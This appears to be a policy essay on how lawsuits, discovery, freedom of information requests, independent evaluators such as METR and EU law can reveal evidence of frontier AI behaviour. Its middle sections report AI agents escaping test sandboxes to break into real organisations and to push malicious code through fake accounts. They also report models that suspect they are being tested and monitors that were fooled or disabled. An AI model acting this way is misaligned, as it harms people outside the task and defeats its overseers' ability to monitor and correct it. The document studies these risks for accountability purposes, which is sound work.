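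Juries in New Mexico and California found social media companies liable in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Meta settled with the states in August. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* describes the October suits against OpenAI as an attempt to repeat an approach that won $942 million from Meta, though 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

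Two years after those attorneys general sued, new internal documents about social media were still appearing in court. If the October suits against OpenAI move at the same speed, comparable documents might not emerge until late 2028. They would be useful evidence of what OpenAI knew, but most of them would concern models that few people still used.

### How evidence stays out of public view

Protective orders usually keep a company's documents private until a lawyer files them in court to support an argument. American courts then normally presume that the public may see the filed documents, and anyone who wants them sealed has to give the judge a good reason. Outsiders therefore tend to see the documents that help one side win a motion. Favorable test results may stay private unless the company's lawyers want to use them.

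In the Raine case, OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal, citing their sensitivity. In December 2025, the family chose to keep only a selected portion sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision. Adam Raine's chats contain intimate details about him and his relatives, so some secrecy is reasonable. But outsiders could use a nearly complete transcript to check the lawyers' quotations and OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals to help.

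Court procedure caused further delay. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a Superior Court of California order of 3 February 2026, combined 12 lawsuits into one proceeding, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The order paused the cases until a new judge took over. During the pause, the parties could not file motions about discovery but still had to negotiate over unanswered requests. Combining the cases saves OpenAI from answering the same questions 12 times and lets families share the cost of experts. The lawyers who asked for the cases to be combined expected discovery to involve terabytes of data.

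Tech Justice Law (2026) expects three lawsuits it filed in October to join the proceeding, including one over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib. No internal OpenAI documents from these cases appear to be public yet. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to "reserve judgment" because early filings often leave out relevant circumstances. This is sensible advice about the complaints, but OpenAI could help by publishing its 2024 test plans for GPT-4o.

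A settlement can end discovery at any point. Education Week's *TikTok Settles as Social Media Giants Face Landmark Trial* (2026) reports that TikTok and the owner of Snapchat settled shortly before a major trial in January 2026, leaving Meta and YouTube as defendants. Neither company that settled disclosed the terms. Protective orders often require lawyers to return or destroy confidential documents when a case ends, so the next family to sue may have to request them again.

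Families have good reasons to settle anyway. Doe (2025), a parent who testified anonymously to the Senate, said that Character.AI pushed the family towards private arbitration and fought to keep their case out of public view. Doe also said the company made their son give a deposition while he was in a mental health institution, against his doctors' advice. A settlement spares a family more of this, and it would be unfair to expect them to refuse one to help researchers.

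State governments are better placed to insist on publication. When American states settled with the big tobacco companies in 1998, they required the companies to put litigation documents online, and researchers have used those files ever since. The attorneys general suing OpenAI could demand the same for its safety tests and internal research, with users' names and dangerous instructions removed.

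## Which frontier model behaviours these methods can reach

If the attorneys general forced OpenAI to publish its safety tests and internal research, outsiders would still see only behaviour that somebody had tested for or recorded. All the legal routes require that somebody made and kept a record, and that the law applies to whoever holds it.

The table applies this to five behaviours that safety researchers worry about. In an agent task, a model uses software tools to do a multi-step job, such as fixing a program or searching a network.

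| Behaviour | Record that would show it | Who holds it, and whether it survives | Most useful legal route | What that route can establish, and why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying training text | Chats, and the original text | The developer has the chats unless users delete them. The publisher has the text. | Discovery | How often it happens, because a program can search millions of chats for exact matches |
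| Giving users harmful advice | The whole conversation, and ideally what the user did next | The user and the developer, until they delete it | Access request for one person's chats, discovery for a large sample | That it happened. A rate requires a fair sample and a judgement about each suspicious chat. |
| Acting differently when tested | The same tasks in tests and in ordinary use, with the model's written reasoning | Mostly the developer. Government testers keep some test records. | Discovery, or a freedom of information request to a government tester | Very little, because matching pairs seldom exist unless somebody creates them |
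| Exceeding permissions in agent tasks | A log of the agent's actions, and the permissions it had | The developer, the customer and the owner of any system the agent entered. Some services store no logs. | Discovery, if a victim sues | Single incidents, because victims may never notice the others |
| Anything done by unreleased models | Internal test results and usage logs | The developer, and sometimes an evaluator or regulator | Discovery, if the lawsuit concerns that model | Very little, because outsiders rarely know enough to sue or to ask for a particular document |

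Copying is the easiest behaviour to detect because experts can compare a chat with the original. If 40 consecutive words match a newspaper article, they match regardless of who runs the search or what the user intended. Such a long match almost never happens by chance, so the search produces few false alarms. In the New York copyright case, both sides' experts arrived at roughly one copied passage per million chats.

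Harmful advice is hard to identify because there is no original to compare it with. Advice to double a dose may repeat instructions from the user's doctor or put the user in danger, and the chat may not contain enough information to tell which.

### Finding one chat in ten million

If each chat has a probability p of showing a behaviour, and the chats are independent, the chance that n chats contain at least one case is:

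1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ 1 − e<sup>−pn</sup>

Suppose a chatbot explains how to make a dangerous poison once in every 10 million chats. In 20 million logs, the size of the sample in the copyright case, the expected number of such replies (pn) is 2, and the chance of finding at least one is about 86%. If 258 people, the number of drivers in the Uber study, each donated an export of 1,000 chats, pn would be 0.0258 and the chance about 2.5%. Matching the 20 million logs would take 20,000 donors. Yet if a billion people each had ten chats a week, they would receive about 1,000 such replies a week.

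Somebody then has to find the two cases among the 20 million logs. A detector that caught both and wrongly flagged just 0.1% of harmless chats would raise about 20,000 false alarms, so only about one flag in 10,000 would be real. A person who spent two minutes on each flag would need about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. A well-funded litigant could pay for that, but if the reader misjudged 1% of the harmless chats that were flagged, the final list would include about 200 false alarms along with the two real cases.

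After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

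In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among transcripts that its first search had missed. According to its September assessment, it then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe. These incidents comprised seven runs, or about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts. One person working full time and spending two minutes on each flagged transcript would have needed about 150 years to read them all.

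Using a model as the reader creates a different risk, because the text it reads can mislead it. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the most serious of the incidents because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The large scan did find that incident again, but it may have missed others where the reasoning contained a similar argument.

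### Break-ins that the victims did not notice

The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins, so they had no reason to sue. If the company had not disclosed the break-ins, the victims might never have known what to ask for.

Even a victim that finds an intrusion in its server logs can see only what the agent did, not what its operator had told it or allowed it to do. In Anthropic's tests, the full record also leaves some room for argument about permissions, because none of the prompts specified which systems Claude could attack.

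A break-in could be easier to investigate when the victim is a public body. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) mentions that autonomous OpenAI agents also breached Australian government websites. Anyone could ask the affected agencies for their incident reports under Australia's freedom of information law, although the agencies would probably withhold technical details for security reasons.

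California's law on frontier models does not fill the gap. Goyal and colleagues say its duty to report critical safety incidents did not apply to the Hugging Face breach, because the law defines such incidents narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

Some records of agents' work may not exist. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a service for businesses that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. Businesses have good reason to want this, because their prompts may contain trade secrets or customers' data. But in a later lawsuit, discovery could reach only the customer's own copies and whatever the monitoring had saved.

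### What a transcript cannot answer

A record shows what a model did under one set of conditions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* distinguishes retrospective audits, which examine such records, from prospective audits, which test how a system would behave in situations that have not yet arisen. Anthropic used both kinds of audit on the same incidents and reached different conclusions.

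In July, Anthropic relied mainly on the transcripts. Claude had repeatedly written that the internet it reached was a simulation, and Anthropic took this to be what Claude believed. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to behave as its developers intend). In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

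Its researchers had by then run experiments in which they restarted each model at chosen points in its transcript, changed the evidence in front of it, and recorded what it did next. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems had installed it. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

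An unreleased research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real, which Anthropic treated as an encouraging sign in July. But when researchers re-ran the model, it continued the attack most of the time, so its decision to stop in the transcript may have been luck. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, attacked much less often after the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

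A litigant who obtained only the transcripts could have reached the July conclusion but could not have tested it. The experiments also require the model, its settings and a copy of the test environment. An access request gives no right to these, but a court can order a company to provide them. The publishers' experts in New York were able to query OpenAI's models.

### When the model suspects a test

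A model may realise that it is in an experiment, a problem that mostly doesn't affect logs of ordinary use. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and tested Mythos 5 and other models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. However, the newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the results to real systems.

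The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a related incident in its own tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The article adds that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. The transcripts of the nine runs cannot settle this, because they are all from Mythos 5.

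AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. No access request, freedom of information request or lawsuit seems to have produced a comparable figure.

A model can suspect a test without behaving differently because of it. To measure the effect of suspicion, testers need runs in which the model suspects nothing. If the model writes that it suspects a test in 96% of runs, only 40 in every 1,000 are left. If it misbehaved in 5% of those, testers would see about two cases, far too few for a reliable comparison. The model could also have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without writing it down.

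Discovery could help here by supplying real tasks. An expert could take 10,000 tasks from ordinary use, rerun them in a test, and compare the model's behaviour in the two settings. The expert would still need access to the model, and someone would have to remove personal details without making the tasks look artificial.

### Evaluators inside the companies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has seen far more of unreleased models than litigants have. The publishers' experts in New York used unreleased OpenAI models, but only to look for copied articles.

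METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. The companies let METR study their most capable internal models and gave it non-public information about how staff used them. The main finding, as summarised in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but they could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it.

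For the same project, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would be stronger against a real model than this result suggests, because they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Even so, an outsider could not have learned from a document describing the monitors that they could be disabled or fooled this easily.

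For METR's October 2026 review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes relied only on the internal version of an August report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause such harm. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

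That last finding is valuable because the public report alone would have given readers too favourable an impression, but readers cannot check it without seeing the examples. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but outsiders cannot tell whether the veto right made the first draft more cautious.

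The terms vary a good deal between projects. For an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) worked without payment, had access to the model for ten business days, and let Anthropic review and edit the summary. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff almost the same internal access as its own risk team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic has no veto over their risk analysis. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) describes this arrangement in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

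Deeper access has not made the evidence public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state how much they depended on the redacted material.

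METR has also publicly disagreed with Anthropic while working under such terms. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on evaluators' opaque judgement. Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies rarely make claims an auditor could confirm or refute. The need for transparency is a good reason to value court records, which opponents can examine and contest, although a protective order can make evidence in a lawsuit just as opaque to the public.

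The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face breach was more restricted than METR's recent work at Anthropic. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days in OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information.

AISI kept more control over its conclusions than a company does when it investigates itself, but it still depends on developers for early access to their models. No outsider had checked Anthropic's September assessment when it appeared, and the company chose the methods and which transcripts to release. The assessment is more credible because Anthropic criticised its own model and its July account, and published the Mythos 5 transcript. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to more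 transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information.

### How much access an audit needs

Goyal and colleagues tested whether more data or computing power can make up for less access to a model. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors. They then varied how much of the model each probe could see, from its final answers to its internal calculations, along with the number of queries and the size of the probe. The probes had three tasks:

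- To measure a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups, they used 1,650 small models. More queries and larger probes helped more than deeper access.
- To detect manipulation, they used 1,500 small models whose developer sometimes reported the answer to a different input. Access to the models' internal calculations was decisive.
- To detect lies, they used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer made a large difference, and further layers added little. With kinds of lies that the probes had not seen in training, more access sometimes failed to help.

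The fairness result suggests that Hanna Reid, the invented job applicant, may be able to answer her question about the screening tool with a large set of scores, without the vendor's weights. But that experiment used tiny models with five inputs and artificial data, so the exact trade-off will not carry over to a commercial product. In the manipulation experiment, the auditor had only technical means of catching a dishonest developer, whereas a court can also question the developer's engineers under oath and punish the company for false answers.

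More data help an auditor only if the data are good. *Access Denied* simulated audits of two models, one predicting whether people would reoffend and one predicting their healthcare coverage. The auditor tried to estimate how differently each model treated two groups. Even for this task, among the simplest in the field, removing or anonymising information about individuals could make the estimates unreliable. Judges and regulators should therefore consider how any redactions they order would affect the analysis. Sometimes a company could protect privacy better by calculating the totals an auditor needs, as long as someone can verify the calculation.

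Access to the model seems more important for detecting lies and hidden aims. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which one team had a model's weights and training data and another could only query it. The first team discovered an objective hidden in the model, and the second did not. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats the ability to query a system as the minimum for a meaningful audit. Most access requests and freedom of information requests do not provide even that, though Rotterdam's welfare model is an exception.

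### What European regulators can demand

Regulators can compel access without suing or relying on a company's goodwill. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The office can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could use these powers.

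Evaluations under Article 92 suit questions about test awareness and agents much better than access requests do, because the evaluators can choose the inputs and repeat an experiment. They may not reach unreleased models, because the act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model that only its own staff use. Because of the confidentiality rules, the public might see the Commission's decision but not the evidence.

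The Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a more direct role. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission can inspect these companies and demand explanations of their algorithms. The companies must also undergo an independent audit every year. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* puts the maximum fine for breaking the rules at 6% of worldwide turnover.

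Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers vetted by a national regulator obtain data for studying systemic risks. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it has to propose another way of providing suitable data.

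Article 40 requests could work better than discovery for studying harmful advice, since researchers do not need an injured client and can ask for a random sample of conversations. But Article 40 covers a chatbot only if it is a designated service or part of one. A coding agent that a developer sells directly to businesses would probably fall outside it, even if the agent had caused the same kind of break-in as Anthropic's test models.
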